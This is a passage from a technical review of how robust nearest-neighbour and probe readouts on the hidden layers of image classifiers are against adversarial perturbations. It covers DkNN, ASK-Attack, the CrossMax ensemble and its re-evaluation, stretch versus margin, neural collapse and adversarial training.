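| 2 | 76.75% | 50.14% |
| 3 | 55.79% | 11.44% |

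The deeper readout is more accurate at small budgets because it makes fewer mistakes even without an attack. It quickly falls behind as the budget grows, and trails by 44 points at a budget of 3. Whether the deeper layer counts as more or less robust therefore depends partly on the budget.

An imperfect search could exaggerate this difference. With *k* = 5, Sitawarin and Wagner's stronger 2020 attack reduced the gap in the mean change needed at the two depths from 1.22 to 0.67. The remaining gap is good evidence that some of the decline is real, at least for ℓ2 changes to handwritten digits. However, the comparison covers only the input and one late layer, so it doesn't show how robustness changes between them.

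For photographs, the best evidence comes from *ASK*, in which Wang and colleagues attacked the third and fourth convolutional blocks separately. Their results show how strongly the choice of block to attack affects the apparent trend. The networks were adversarially trained, though, so the results may not carry over to the ordinary VGG16 used for the layer curves.

In the CIFAR-10 network, the apparent trend in adversarial accuracy with depth depends on which block is attacked. When the attack targets the fourth block, accuracy is 49.0% at the third block and 36.7% at the fourth, so it seems to fall by 12 points with depth. When the attack targets the third block, accuracy is 35.1% at the third and 55.2% at the fourth, an apparent rise of 20 points. When each block is tested against the attack made for it, the accuracies are 35.1% and 36.7%, and the trend almost disappears. The attacked block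 and the block being read were at most one block apart in these tests, whereas in the 2021 curves the first readout was four blocks further from the output than the last.

Accuracy under a direct attack can also overstate robustness if the attack is weak. The next table gives the accuracy of single-block readouts with cosine similarity and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It includes a cruder version of ASK-Attack that picks reference examples at random instead of searching for the nearest ones.

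| Direct attack | CIFAR-10, third block | CIFAR-10, fourth block | Imagenette, third block | Imagenette, fourth block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 sigmoid attack | 60.7% | 50.8% | 51.4% | 56.5% |
| AdvKNN | 58.9% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 44.9% |
| ASK-Attack, random examples | 46.4% | 39.2% | 47.5% | 30.8% |
| ASK-Attack, nearest examples | 35.1% | 36.7% | 34.4% | 26.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the three weaker attacks make the third block look 7 to 10 points more robust than the fourth, but the strongest attack removes this lead. On Imagenette, the third block keeps a lead of about 8 points, half its lead under the cruder version of ASK-Attack, although the sigmoid attack reverses the order of the blocks. Wang and colleagues remark that their attack, unlike the earlier ones, doesn't get weaker in the lower layer.

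Even the third block's remaining lead over the fourth on Imagenette may partly reflect how the attack searches for adversarial examples. With Euclidean distance, the standard ASK-Attack reduced accuracy to 35.9% at the third block and 26.6% at the fourth. A targeted version, which pushes each image towards one chosen class, reduced accuracy at the third block to 29.4% but was slightly less effective against the fourth. Taking the more damaging attack for each block shrinks the lead from about 9 percentage points to about 3.

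The difference between blocks also depends on the budget. At 4/255, the two Imagenette blocks scored 55.2% and 56.2% with cosine similarity, so the third block leads only at the larger budget. Similarly, the third and fourth blocks of a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, scored 64.1% and 64.7% at 4/255, but 37.6% and 30.6% at 8/255.

Wang and colleagues describe the results for the other three blocks but give no figures. They chose the third and fourth because these had the highest adversarial accuracy. The first two blocks had not learned good features and did poorly on both ordinary and attacked images, while the fifth was about as fragile as the output. Adversarial accuracy therefore peaks in the middle of these adversarially trained networks. A readout that mislabels many unaltered images can't do well on attacked ones, which limits the earliest layers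 even if an attack barely moves their representations.

### The dispute over intermediate-layer ensembles

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) revisited the idea that hidden layers resist attacks on the output, using linear probes instead of a neighbour search. A probe is a single linear layer trained to predict the class from one layer's representation while the network stays fixed. They adapted ResNet152, a much deeper network than VGG16, to CIFAR-10 and attached probes throughout it.

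They then attacked the network's output on 128 images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On unaltered images, the probes' accuracy rose from layer to layer. The attack reduced their accuracy only slightly except in the last few layers, which were also the only layers where the probability of the attacker's chosen class rose. For example, most probes still classified an image of a dog as a dog after the attack had made the network label it a car.

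This part of their experiment has the same limitation as the VGG16 curves, but they also attacked the probes directly, at several depths from the first layer to near the last, and recorded the effect on every other probe. Accuracy fell to zero at whichever layer they attacked. Attacks on early layers had little effect on the middle and late ones, and attacks on middle or late layers had little effect elsewhere.

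A tester who attacked only an early layer of this network would conclude that robustness increases with depth. The early layers withstood the attack on the output because it was not aimed at them. This is the clearest demonstration that a curve from one attack can't rank the layers by robustness, although it concerns probes rather than neighbour votes. The direct attacks don't rank them either, because every attacked layer scored zero at a budget of 8/255. A layer that failed at 1/255 would look the same at that budget as one that failed only at 7/255.

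An output attack also begins to do damage at different depths in the two networks. In VGG16, the accuracy of the combined vote of the third and fourth blocks had already collapsed, while in ResNet152 most layers were barely affected. The depth of the network, the type of readout or the strength of the attack could each explain the difference.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a defence on the finding that attacks stay local. If an attack fools only some layers, combining the probes' predictions should recover the right label. Averaging the probes' scores (logits) is risky because one badly fooled layer can outweigh all the others, so they devised a rule called CrossMax. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then does the same for each class across the layers. Finally, it takes the score at a fixed rank for each class, such as the third highest.

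Take an invented example with three layers, where the rule keeps the second-highest score:

| Layer | Cat, original score | Dog, original score | Cat, after subtraction | Dog, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Middle | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Late, fooled | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |

The original scores average 3 for cat and 8.3 for dog, so averaging returns "dog", the fooled layer's label. CrossMax keeps 0 for cat and −1 for dog and returns "cat". DkNN similarly limits each layer's influence by giving every layer the same number of votes.

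The full defence also feeds the network several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts. Three such models together reached an adversarial accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The attack was AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with a budget of 8/255. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attribute about 40 percentage points of the CIFAR-10 accuracy to the multiple resolutions, about 20 to combining three models and about 10 to combining layers. The layers' share was larger on CIFAR-100.

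Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, showed that most of this robustness was illusory. They trained the defence with its published code and confirmed that it did well under AutoAttack. They then tested the attack by modifying the model so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original evaluation found one in only 60% of cases, so it was too weak to support the claim of robustness.

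The main obstacle was CrossMax. It keeps a single score per class, and the layer supplying that score changes with the image, so its gradient is a poor guide for an attacker. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version and transferred the images to the real defence. They also averaged the gradient over many random draws to cancel the noise. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images as they added each improvement to the attack.

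| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD against the averaged version | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Unusually, this transferred attack does more damage than a direct attack on the defence. It works because the averaged version has the same layers and probes as the real defence but a much more useful gradient.

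The first version of this re-evaluation had a bug. Its attack ran in several stages and measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's result, so the total change could be up to ten times the permitted budget. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected attack. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final images and checking them with a separate program.

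The re-evaluation undermines the conclusion that an attacker can't fool many layers together, and the original case for DkNN rested on a similar assumption. An attack on the average of all the probes targets every probed layer, and on CIFAR-10 it left only about one image in nine with the right label. This doesn't contradict the finding that an attack on one layer mostly has little effect on distant layers, because the re-evaluation tests the whole defence and a single-layer attack isn't designed to affect the other layers.

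### An experiment that would isolate depth

An experiment to isolate the effect of depth would use a single, ordinarily trained network and apply a kNN classifier to every layer, with the same *k* and distance measure. Each classifier would be tested against a direct attack tuned for its layer, and on the images made to attack the other layers and the output. Its adversarial accuracy would be the share of test images it classifies correctly under all of these attacks. If this accuracy still fell with depth, the target of the attack could not explain the decline.

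*ASK* includes a small version of this test on two blocks of an adversarially trained network, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran a large one with linear probes. Neither establishes how accuracy changes with depth for neighbour votes on an ordinary network. Testing such a network would also require perturbation budgets smaller than 8/255, or a search for the smallest successful perturbation, because otherwise adversarial accuracy might be zero at every layer.

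For a fair comparison between layers, the attacks would have to be about equally thorough in each one. One check is to increase the number of attack steps until accuracy stops falling. When Wang and colleagues increased the steps from 20 to 100 for the fourth block of the CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell only from 36.7% to 36.0%, but they report no such check for the third block. Different starting points and targeted attacks would also be needed, since a search can stop improving before it finds the best perturbation.

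Deeper readouts make fewer mistakes before the attack. To account for this, the comparison could include only images that every readout labels correctly before the attack. Any difference in adversarial accuracy on those images would come from the perturbations. Results for all images would still matter to someone choosing a layer for practical use. In the MNIST comparison, for example, the third layer's better standard accuracy more than made up for its greater sensitivity at a budget of 1.

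## Why are deeper layers easier to fool?

A deeper layer can label unaltered images better and attacked images worse because accuracy and robustness depend on different quantities. With one neighbour, an unaltered image gets the right label whenever its margin is positive, however small. Resistance to attack depends on the margin divided by the stretch, the factor by which the network has enlarged a small input change by the time it reaches the layer. Several groups have measured stretching directly, but explanations of why ordinary training produces so much of it are still largely conjecture.

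### Margin divided by stretch

For one neighbour, the guaranteed radius is *m*/(2*L*), where *m* is the margin and *L* the stretch. Suppose an image has a margin of 1 in pixel space, where the stretch is 1, and a margin of 10 in a deep layer, where the stretch is 26. The guarantee covers changes up to 0.5 in pixel space but only up to 10/52, or about 0.19, in the deep layer, because the stretch has grown more than the margin.

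The deep layer weakens the first image's protection but corrects the label of a second image. This second image has a margin of −0.2 in pixel space, so the vote there mislabels it. In the deep layer its margin is 3, so the label is right and standard accuracy rises, but the guarantee covers changes of only 0.06.

The margin and the attacker's change can grow at only slightly different rates per layer. If each of ten layers multiplies the margin by 1.26 and the attacker's change by 1.39, the margin grows about 10-fold in total and the change about 27-fold. Each layer reduces the radius by only 9%.

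The ratio can also fall because margins shrink. Sitawarin and Wagner designed an autoencoder that could not stretch distances, and the certificates imply that its mean margin fell from about 1.9 at the input to 0.8 in the bottleneck.

### Measuring the stretch

The usual measure of local stretching is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives with one row for each activation in the layer and one column for each pixel. For a very small change δ, it predicts how the representation moves:

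$$f_l(x+\delta)-f_l(x)\approx J_l(x)\,\delta$$

The spectral norm of this matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any change:

$$\|J_l(x)\|=\max_{\delta\neq 0}\frac{\|J_l(x)\,\delta\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

If a network multiplies changes to one pixel by 26 and changes to another by 0.5, the norm is 26. An attacker will change the first pixel, while random noise will change both.

Sitawarin and Wagner computed this norm, averaged over 1,000 test images, at the third convolutional layer of several MNIST networks, and also estimated local intrinsic dimension (LID) there. One network was trained with an additional term, the soft nearest neighbour loss, which here rewarded tight clusters of same-class images. Two others, an autoencoder and a variational autoencoder, learned to reconstruct images without labels. The variational autoencoder encodes each image as a probability distribution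 instead of a single vector.

| Where the vote searches | Jacobian norm | LID |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1 | 12.87 |
| Ordinary network | 26.24 | 8.51 |
| Soft nearest neighbour loss | 37.83 | 7.00 |
| Autoencoder | 1.47 | 14.48 |
| Variational autoencoder | 2.12 | 9.38 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 9.45 | 6.58 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 1.76 | 6.47 |
| Autoencoder with ℓ2 adversarial training | 0.29 | 9.74 |

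The norm matches robustness fairly well. The network trained with the soft nearest neighbour loss stretched changes most and was the easiest to fool, while the autoencoder and the ℓ2-trained network stretched them little and were among the hardest. LID predicts robustness much less well. The autoencoder has the highest LID in the table, which should make it fragile, and the soft nearest neighbour network has one of the lowest.

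Sitawarin and Wagner's usual attack made the ℓ∞-trained network look very robust, but they suspected that the attack was failing. A different attack, which uses only the predicted labels, found much smaller successful changes. The norm of 9.45, well above those of the most robust networks in the table, also suggests that the network is less robust than the usual attack indicated.

But a small norm is not enough to make a network robust. The variational autoencoder's norm was about 12 times smaller than the ordinary network's, yet the mean ℓ2 change needed to fool the vote was almost the same (2.09 against 2.11). With adversarial training added, the autoencoder's norm was six times smaller than the ℓ2-trained network's, but the two were about equally robust.

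One possible reason is that the norm doesn't measure the margin. If robustness were exactly proportional to margin divided by stretch, the variational autoencoder's margins would have to be about one-twelfth the size of the ordinary network's. Sitawarin and Wagner don't report margins for these networks, so this is a guess.

The Jacobian norm also measures only how a layer responds to very small changes to an image. Suppose images vary only along a line. A test image and its right-class neighbour both lie at 0, and the nearest wrong-class example lies at 6. One layer multiplies every position by 10. Another outputs 0 up to position 0.5, rises steadily to 60 at position 1, and stays there. Both layers place the two training examples at 0 and 60, so the margin is 60 in both. The label changes at position 3 in the first layer and at 0.75 in the second. The Jacobian norm at the test image is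 10 in the first layer and 0 in the second, so the second layer looks perfectly stable even though it is easier to fool.

For the same reason, the average norms in the table can't be used as *L* in the guarantee, where *L* must be the greatest stretch anywhere the attacker might reach.

The table mostly compares networks at a single depth. Its only comparison across depths is between pixels and the ordinary network's third layer. From pixels to that layer, the norm rises from 1 to 26.24, while the mean change needed to fool the vote falls by only a third. Margins must therefore have grown substantially too, by a factor of about 18 if the simple ratio holds. This is consistent with stretch growing faster than margin, but the inference rests on two depths and on an attack that may have missed smaller changes.

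### Small errors that grow through the layers

Stretching may simply accumulate. In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel attributed adversarial examples to perturbations that successive layers gradually magnify. To a first approximation, the perturbation at layer *l* is the product of the individual layers' Jacobians applied to the original change:

$$\delta_l\approx J_l\,J_{l-1}\cdots J_1\,\delta$$

If most of the factors lengthen the change a little, the product can lengthen it a lot.

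Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, had already measured this growth in Inception v3, an image network trained on the large ImageNet collection. For each layer, they divided the change in the representation by the size of the original representation:

$$E_l=\frac{\|f_l(x')-f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

The relative change is more informative than the raw change, because a layer that only multiplies everything by 10 leaves it the same. Across 30 attacked images, the average relative change at the top layer was far larger for adversarial perturbations than for Gaussian noise.

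They also trained a denoiser to restore the original pixels. Under attacks with a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, it cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy fell slightly from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining error grew from layer to layer until, at the top, it was close to that of the untreated adversarial images. A second denoiser, trained to restore the network's class scores instead, reached 69.2% accuracy, although its images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones.

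The second denoiser's success is partly guaranteed by its design, since the class scores determine the label. The first denoiser's failure is stronger evidence for amplification, because it shows that the amount of pixel noise hardly matters if the remaining noise points in a direction that the network amplifies. Neither result tests robustness to an attacker who knows about the denoiser, because the attacks did not take it into account.

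Other measurements differ on whether the growth is gradual. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes a gradual increase and illustrates it with pictures of a ResNet-50's activations. In *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019) found that the Euclidean change in five convolutional networks stayed small through the convolutional layers and jumped at the final fully connected layer. The cosine change grew steadily through the convolutional layers of three networks and rose and fell in the other two.

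This matters for neighbour votes because the two distances differ on which layers an attack has disturbed. Euclidean distance suggests little change in the convolutional layers, but cosine distance shows that their representations are already changing direction. The jump in Euclidean distance at the final layer also arises partly because Yoon and colleagues divided the distance by the number of activations. The final layer has far fewer activations than the convolutional layers, so the same total change gives a larger value there.

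The broadest recent comparison comes from Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*. They tested four convolutional networks on each of three datasets and measured the squared change per activation in successive parts of each network. The growth at one step is the change after it divided by the change before it:

$$A_k\approx\frac{\|\delta_{k+1}\|_2^2/D_{k+1}}{\|\delta_k\|_2^2/D_k}$$

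Here *D* is the number of activations. Each step has a normal limit, set using harmless alterations (crops, mirror images and random noise). On average, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit at one or more steps, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered images. The step with the largest growth factor accounted for 70% of the sum of the growth factors.

The step with the largest growth usually came late in the network. On CIFAR-10, it was most often the last step, into the class scores, in all four networks. On CIFAR-100 and in the two ResNets on ImageNet, it was the step into the last convolutional stage. In the two VGG networks on ImageNet, it was the first step.

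The 70% figure probably makes the growth look more concentrated than it is, because Yun and colleagues add the growth factors instead of multiplying them. If four steps have factors of 8, 2, 2 and 2, the first makes up 57% of the sum, although the other three together also enlarge the change eightfold. Yun and colleagues also divide by the number of activations, so a step from 512 activations to 10 counts as 51-fold growth even if the length of the change stays the same.

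A more basic problem with using these results to explain the decline with depth is that nearly all the attacks targeted the network's output, so they selected perturbations that the later layers would enlarge. Some growth in the later layers is therefore guaranteed. None of these studies measured margins either, so they show that perturbations grow, but not that they grow more than the distances between classes do.

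Adding random errors avoids the first problem. *Later Is Better* (2026) tests this on a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Random errors were added at each of 12 layers, and the study recorded how much of each error reached the classifier. Errors from earlier layers grew more, as expected if most later layers enlarge errors or at least do not shrink them. Random errors show only the average growth, and an attacker who searches for the worst direction can cause more.

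*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) follows adversarial perturbations through a transformer by counting the neurons most responsible for their effect. Under its broadest definition of these neurons, few qualified in layers 0 to 2, 30–40% in layers 3 to 8, and up to 60–70% in layers 9 to 11. The share then dropped sharply in the final layer. These percentages show how widely an attack's effect spreads, which is related to stretching but doesn't measure it.

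Accumulation is therefore a well-supported description of what happens to attacked images inside both convolutional networks and transformers. It doesn't explain why training leaves the layers with such large factors.

### Tight clusters

One suggestion is that deeper layers are easier to fool because the network is trained to classify. To separate two classes, it has to move apart images that may be close together in pixel space. If two images are 6 apart at the input and 60 apart in a layer, the mapping from the input to that layer must stretch distances by a factor of at least 10 somewhere between them. Training also pulls images of the same class together, which discards much of the detail that distinguishes them.

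Sitawarin and Wagner suspected that this clustering was why their network trained with the soft nearest neighbour loss was so sensitive. Its low LID and high Jacobian norm fit the idea. The ordinary autoencoder also fits, because it has to keep enough detail to rebuild the image and it amplified changes to its input very little. But the variational autoencoder must rebuild images too, and its nearest-neighbour vote was no more robust than the ordinary network's.

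The geometry of clusters has been studied most closely under the name neural collapse. When training continues long after a network labels every training image correctly, the last hidden layer's representations of each class shrink towards a single point. These points end up equally far apart, with the greatest angles possible. For *C* classes, the cosine of the angle is

$$\cos\theta=-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

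which gives about 96 degrees for ten classes. Large, regular gaps between classes sound like good protection, and earlier work had suggested that they help against attacks.

In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a VGG and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 until the representations of each class formed a cluster. They then perturbed the training images with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. This moved the representations almost all the way to the direction of another class's centre, whereas Gaussian noise of comparable size barely disturbed the clusters.

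The one-dimensional example with the steep layer suggests how this can happen. The layer is flat around each training image and steep in between, so small random moves have no effect. But the steep part need not lie halfway between the classes. If it lies close to one of them, a short move in the right direction moves the representation to the other cluster. Robustness depends on how the layer maps the images between the classes, while the clusters show only where it maps the training images.

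Su and colleagues also tested earlier layers, labelling each image by the nearest class centre, a method similar to the neighbour vote but simpler. In the early layers of an ordinary network, this method labelled about 40% of attacked images correctly, but that accuracy disappeared in later layers. In the early layers, attacked images were also as clustered as clean ones. As with the 2021 layer curves, the attack targeted the network's output, not the early layers, so 40% is only an upper bound on their robustness.

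Their adversarially trained networks are the strongest evidence against clustering as the cause. These networks also developed tight clusters, yet attacked training images stayed near the centres of the correct classes. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, produced robust networks with clusters about ten times looser by the same measure. Networks can therefore be robust with or without tight clusters. Clustering alone does not make a network fragile, though it may contribute to fragility in ordinary networks.

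### Predictive but fragile features

Wang and colleagues explain their layer curves differently. Citing earlier research, they say that ordinary training tends to teach a network non-robust features, which predict the class well but which a small perturbation can reverse.

Suppose two features each average 0 for cats and 4 for dogs, with little variation within either class. The largest allowed perturbation can move the first feature by 1 and the second by 10. A boundary at 2 separates unaltered cats and dogs accurately on either feature, but an attacker can push an image across it only on the second. Ordinary training doesn't take this difference into account, so it will favour the second feature if that feature classifies a few more training images correctly.

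A fragile feature is therefore one with a low ratio of separation to stretch, which ordinary training does nothing to penalise.

Deeper layers are plausibly easier to fool because they keep mainly what predicts the class, so fragile features make up more of the distance between examples. Early layers still contain most of the image, including much that is unrelated to its class, so fragile features have only a small influence on which training examples are nearest. No experiment on neighbour votes has tested this explanation by measuring the share of fragile features in each layer.

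Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training made the neighbour vote much more robust, as the account predicts. But adversarial training also greatly reduces the Jacobian norm, so the improvement doesn't show whether the network learned different features or learned to respond less strongly to the same ones. These explanations may be inseparable, since a network that relies less on a fragile feature also amplifies changes in that feature less.

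Wang and colleagues also suggest that an attack works by moving images away from the distribution of unaltered training examples, into regions where neighbours are a poor guide to an image's class. The jumps between clusters suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. In the last hidden layer of an ordinary network, attacked images lie in much the same direction as unaltered images of the wrong class, where neighbours are plentiful and have the same label.

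### What would flatten or reverse the trend

The decline would stop if each layer increased margins by at least the same factor as it stretched the attacker's change. For example, if a layer raised an image's margin from 1 to 2 and the stretch from 1 to 1.5, the guaranteed radius would grow from 0.5 to 0.67.

Limiting the stretch is the most direct approach. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a bound for networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero:

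$$\|\delta_l\|_2\le\sigma_{\max}(W_l)\,\|\delta_{l-1}\|_2$$

Here σ_max(*W_l*) is the spectral norm of the layer's weight matrix. A layer with a norm below 1 shrinks every perturbation. A layer with a norm above 1 enlarges a perturbation only if it points in a direction that the layer stretches.

Shrinking all distances does not improve robustness if margins shrink equally, so Sitawarin and Wagner call for networks that preserve distances better. But a network that preserved every distance exactly would also leave each input's nearest neighbours unchanged, and their vote would be no more accurate than in pixel space. To gain accuracy without losing robustness, a layer has to scale directions differently, keeping or enlarging the differences between classes while shrinking the changes that an attacker can make.

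Adversarial training pushes a network towards this because it penalises any allowed change that moves an image towards the wrong class. Su and colleagues found that robustness fell quickly with depth in ordinary networks but not in adversarially trained ones. In the direct attacks on two blocks of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this decline also almost vanished. The early layers of the ordinary networks even kept more accuracy than those of the adversarially trained ones, but the two results are not directly comparable because each network was tested on images designed to fool its own output.

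Some ordinary networks shrink perturbations near the end, but too late to prevent errors. In four of the five networks that Yoon and colleagues tested, the cosine change largely disappeared at the final layer, yet all five still mislabelled around two thirds of the images from the strongest attack. The change that remained was enough to put those images on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

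## Can a differently trained network make the neighbours reliable?

Training strongly affects how well a neighbour vote on a network's layers resists attack, and adversarial training has helped far more than any other method. It is less clear whether the vote adds any protection beyond that training. On MNIST, an adversarially trained network's own output was harder to fool than the votes built on its layers. On CIFAR-10, the votes have done better than the output by several percentage points in tests so far.

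### Other ways to train the representations

In June 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner trained the same small MNIST network in seven ways, then froze the weights and put a kNN readout with *k* = 75 on the third convolutional layer. Four of the networks learned from labels: one with ordinary training, one with the soft nearest neighbour loss, and two with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion. Input mixup blends the pixels, while manifold mixup also blends hidden representations.

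The soft nearest neighbour loss measures how far the classes are mixed together in a layer. For a batch of *b* images with representations $a_i$ and labels $y_i$, it is

$$-\frac{1}{b}\sum_i \log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-\|a_i-a_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{j\neq i}e^{-\|a_i-a_j\|^2/T}}$$

For each image, every other image in the batch has a weight that falls quickly with distance, and *T* controls how quickly. The fraction is the share of this weight that goes to the image's own class. For example, if *T* = 1 and an image has one neighbour of its own class at a squared distance of 1 and one of another class at a squared distance of 3, its own class gets 88% of the weight. Minimising the loss raises this share, so the classes separate.

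In a follow-up to DkNN, Frosst, Papernot and Hinton had used the loss with the opposite sign to mix the classes together, because this made adversarial examples easier to detect. Sitawarin and Wagner tried both signs and reported the version that separates the classes, which did better in their tests.

The other three networks learned without class labels: the autoencoder, the variational autoencoder and one that learned to tell which of four rotations an image had undergone. They have no class output to compare with. The table gives the mean ℓ2 change that an attack needed.

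| Training | Network: standard accuracy | Network: mean ℓ2 change | Readout: standard accuracy | Readout: mean ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.78% | 1.47 | 98.70% | 2.11 |
| Soft nearest neighbour loss | 99.19% | 1.25 | 99.40% | 1.71 |
| Input mixup | 98.87% | 0.61 | 98.12% | 2.07 |
| Manifold mixup | 99.17% | 0.97 | 98.38% | 2.23 |
| Autoencoder | – | – | 95.09% | 3.07 |
| Variational autoencoder | – | – | 96.80% | 2.09 |
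| Rotation | – | – | 91.29% | 2.22 |

All four readouts on networks trained with labels look harder to fool than the networks themselves. But Sitawarin and Wagner attacked the networks with the Carlini-Wagner attack and the readouts with a version of their own 2019 attack, which often failed to find small perturbations. With ordinary training, the readout's lead was 43% in these figures but only 9% under their stronger 2020 attack.

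The input mixup result is the most suspicious. With changes of up to 1, the network labelled 3% of images correctly and the readout 81%, although only one layer of weights separates the representation from the network's output. Either that last layer is extremely fragile or the attack on the readout missed many changes that would have fooled it. It is hard to tell which, because the 2020 tests did not include mixup.

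The soft nearest neighbour loss produced the most accurate readout and the easiest to fool. The autoencoder's readout looks robust, with a mean change of 3.07 needed to fool it. Sitawarin and Wagner checked this result on 100 images with a boundary attack, which needs only the predicted labels and no gradient, and their own attack always found smaller changes. However, the readout was about as accurate and as hard to fool as plain kNN on pixels, and the autoencoder stretches small changes very little, so it may have left the distances between images much as they were. Its readout would then have the same strengths and weaknesses as a vote on pixels, and the figure of 3.07 would be doubtful, because the stronger attack of 2020 cut the mean change for plain kNN by about a third.

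Training without labels did not help in the other two cases. The rotation network identified rotations with 99.29% accuracy, which surprised Sitawarin and Wagner because digits such as 1, 6, 8 and 9 can look much the same when rotated. They suspected that it relied on subtle clues that an attacker could easily change. On CIFAR-10, most readouts on networks trained without labels were too inaccurate to be worth attacking. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) cites earlier work reporting that classifiers built on DINO, a more recent method that learns from unlabelled images, resist adversarial examples no better than those trained with labels.

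### Adversarial training under a readout

Sitawarin and Wagner also trained some of the MNIST networks on attacked images. With ℓ2 adversarial training, the network itself had a standard accuracy of 94.70%, and attacks had to change an image by 2.91 on average to fool it. The readout on its third layer did better on both measures, with 97.26% and 3.04.

Adversarial training improved the rotation network most, raising its readout's standard accuracy from 91.29% to 97.16% and the mean change needed to fool it from 2.22 to 3.00. The gain in accuracy was unexpected, because adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy. Sitawarin and Wagner suggest that it forces a network to learn features that are hard to alter, which images of the same class are more likely to share. The images of each class would then lie closer together, even though the network never saw a class label. The autoencoder's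 readout gained about one percentage point of accuracy, to 96.41%, and stayed about as hard to fool, at 3.02.

They then moved to CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet. The last three columns show accuracy when the ℓ2 change is limited.

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Mean ℓ2 change | Up to 0.5 | Up to 1 | Up to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.99% | 0.212 | 3.32% | 0.18% | 0.06% |
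| Readout on it | 93.01% | 0.143 | 0.12% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Adversarially trained network | 80.45% | 1.24 | 68.47% | 49.24% | 27.05% |
| Readout on it | 79.45% | 2.30 | 74.47% | 63.70% | 51.51% |

On the ordinary network, the neighbour vote gave no protection on these photographs, and the readout was easier to fool than the network's own output. A weak attack can't explain this, since it could only have made the readout look more robust than it is.

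On the adversarially trained network, the readout almost doubled the mean change needed, but the tests with limited budgets suggest a smaller improvement. About half of all images still had the right label at a budget of 1.5, so the median change needed was around 1.5. A minority of images with much larger changes pulled the mean up to 2.30. Some of those images may be that robust, but searches that got stuck before finding a smaller change would produce the same result.

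The 2020 re-test gives reason to doubt the searches. To test the stronger attack, Sitawarin and Wagner trained an MNIST network on ℓ2 perturbations of up to 3 and built several neighbour classifiers on it. They again used the Carlini-Wagner attack on the network itself.

| Classifier on the adversarially trained network | Standard accuracy | 2019 attack | 2020 attack | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
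| Network's own output | 96.47% | – | – | 2.83 |
| DkNN, four layers, *k* = 75 | 97.73% | 2.68 | 2.46 | – |
| One-layer readout, *k* = 5 | 98.71% | 2.93 | 2.30 | – |
| Dubey and colleagues' combined layers, *k* = 50 | 96.80% | 2.70 | 2.40 | – |

Under the 2019 attack, the one-layer readout looked slightly more robust than the network. The stronger attack fooled it with a mean change 22% smaller, which was 19% below the network's. The mean change was 13% below the network's for DkNN and 15% below for the combined layers. No neighbour classifier in the study, whichever network it used, beat the adversarially trained network used alone.

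The comparison uses 100 images per classifier. A better attack on the network's output might narrow the gap, but the searches are more likely to have missed small changes that alter the neighbours' votes.

Training clearly did most of the work. It raised the one-layer readout's figure from 1.52 on the ordinary network to 2.30.

The readout's one advantage was its accuracy on unaltered digits, where its error rate was 1.3%, compared with 3.5% for the adversarially trained network. Sitawarin and Wagner argued in 2019 that a network trained to ignore small changes has trouble separating similar images of different classes, and that a neighbour vote could separate them without giving up robustness. The re-test supports the first half of this argument. On MNIST, the vote recovered most of the lost accuracy but lost some robustness.

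The re-test did not cover CIFAR-10, so the figure of 2.30 for photographs still comes from the weaker attack. If the stronger attack reduced it by the same 22%, it would fall to about 1.8, well above the network's 1.24. But there is no particular reason to expect the same reduction on a different dataset.

### Adding attacked examples to the search

If attacked images land in parts of a layer where the clean training examples are a poor guide to the correct class, one remedy is to store attacked training examples there too. Wang and colleagues do this in DAEkNN (deep adversarially-enhanced *k*-nearest neighbours).

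The method starts with an adversarially trained network. For CIFAR-10, the perturbation budget in training is 4 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. After training, the method runs PGD against the network on the clean training images, with a budget of 8, and stores the attacked copies with their true labels.

To label a new input, DAEkNN makes two separate searches in each voting layer. One finds the *K* nearest clean examples and the other the *K* nearest attacked examples. The method then adds up each class's shares of the neighbours, with weights:

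$$y=\arg\max_c\sum_{l}\left[\omega_a^l\,p_a^l(c)+\omega_b^l\,p_b^l(c)\right]$$

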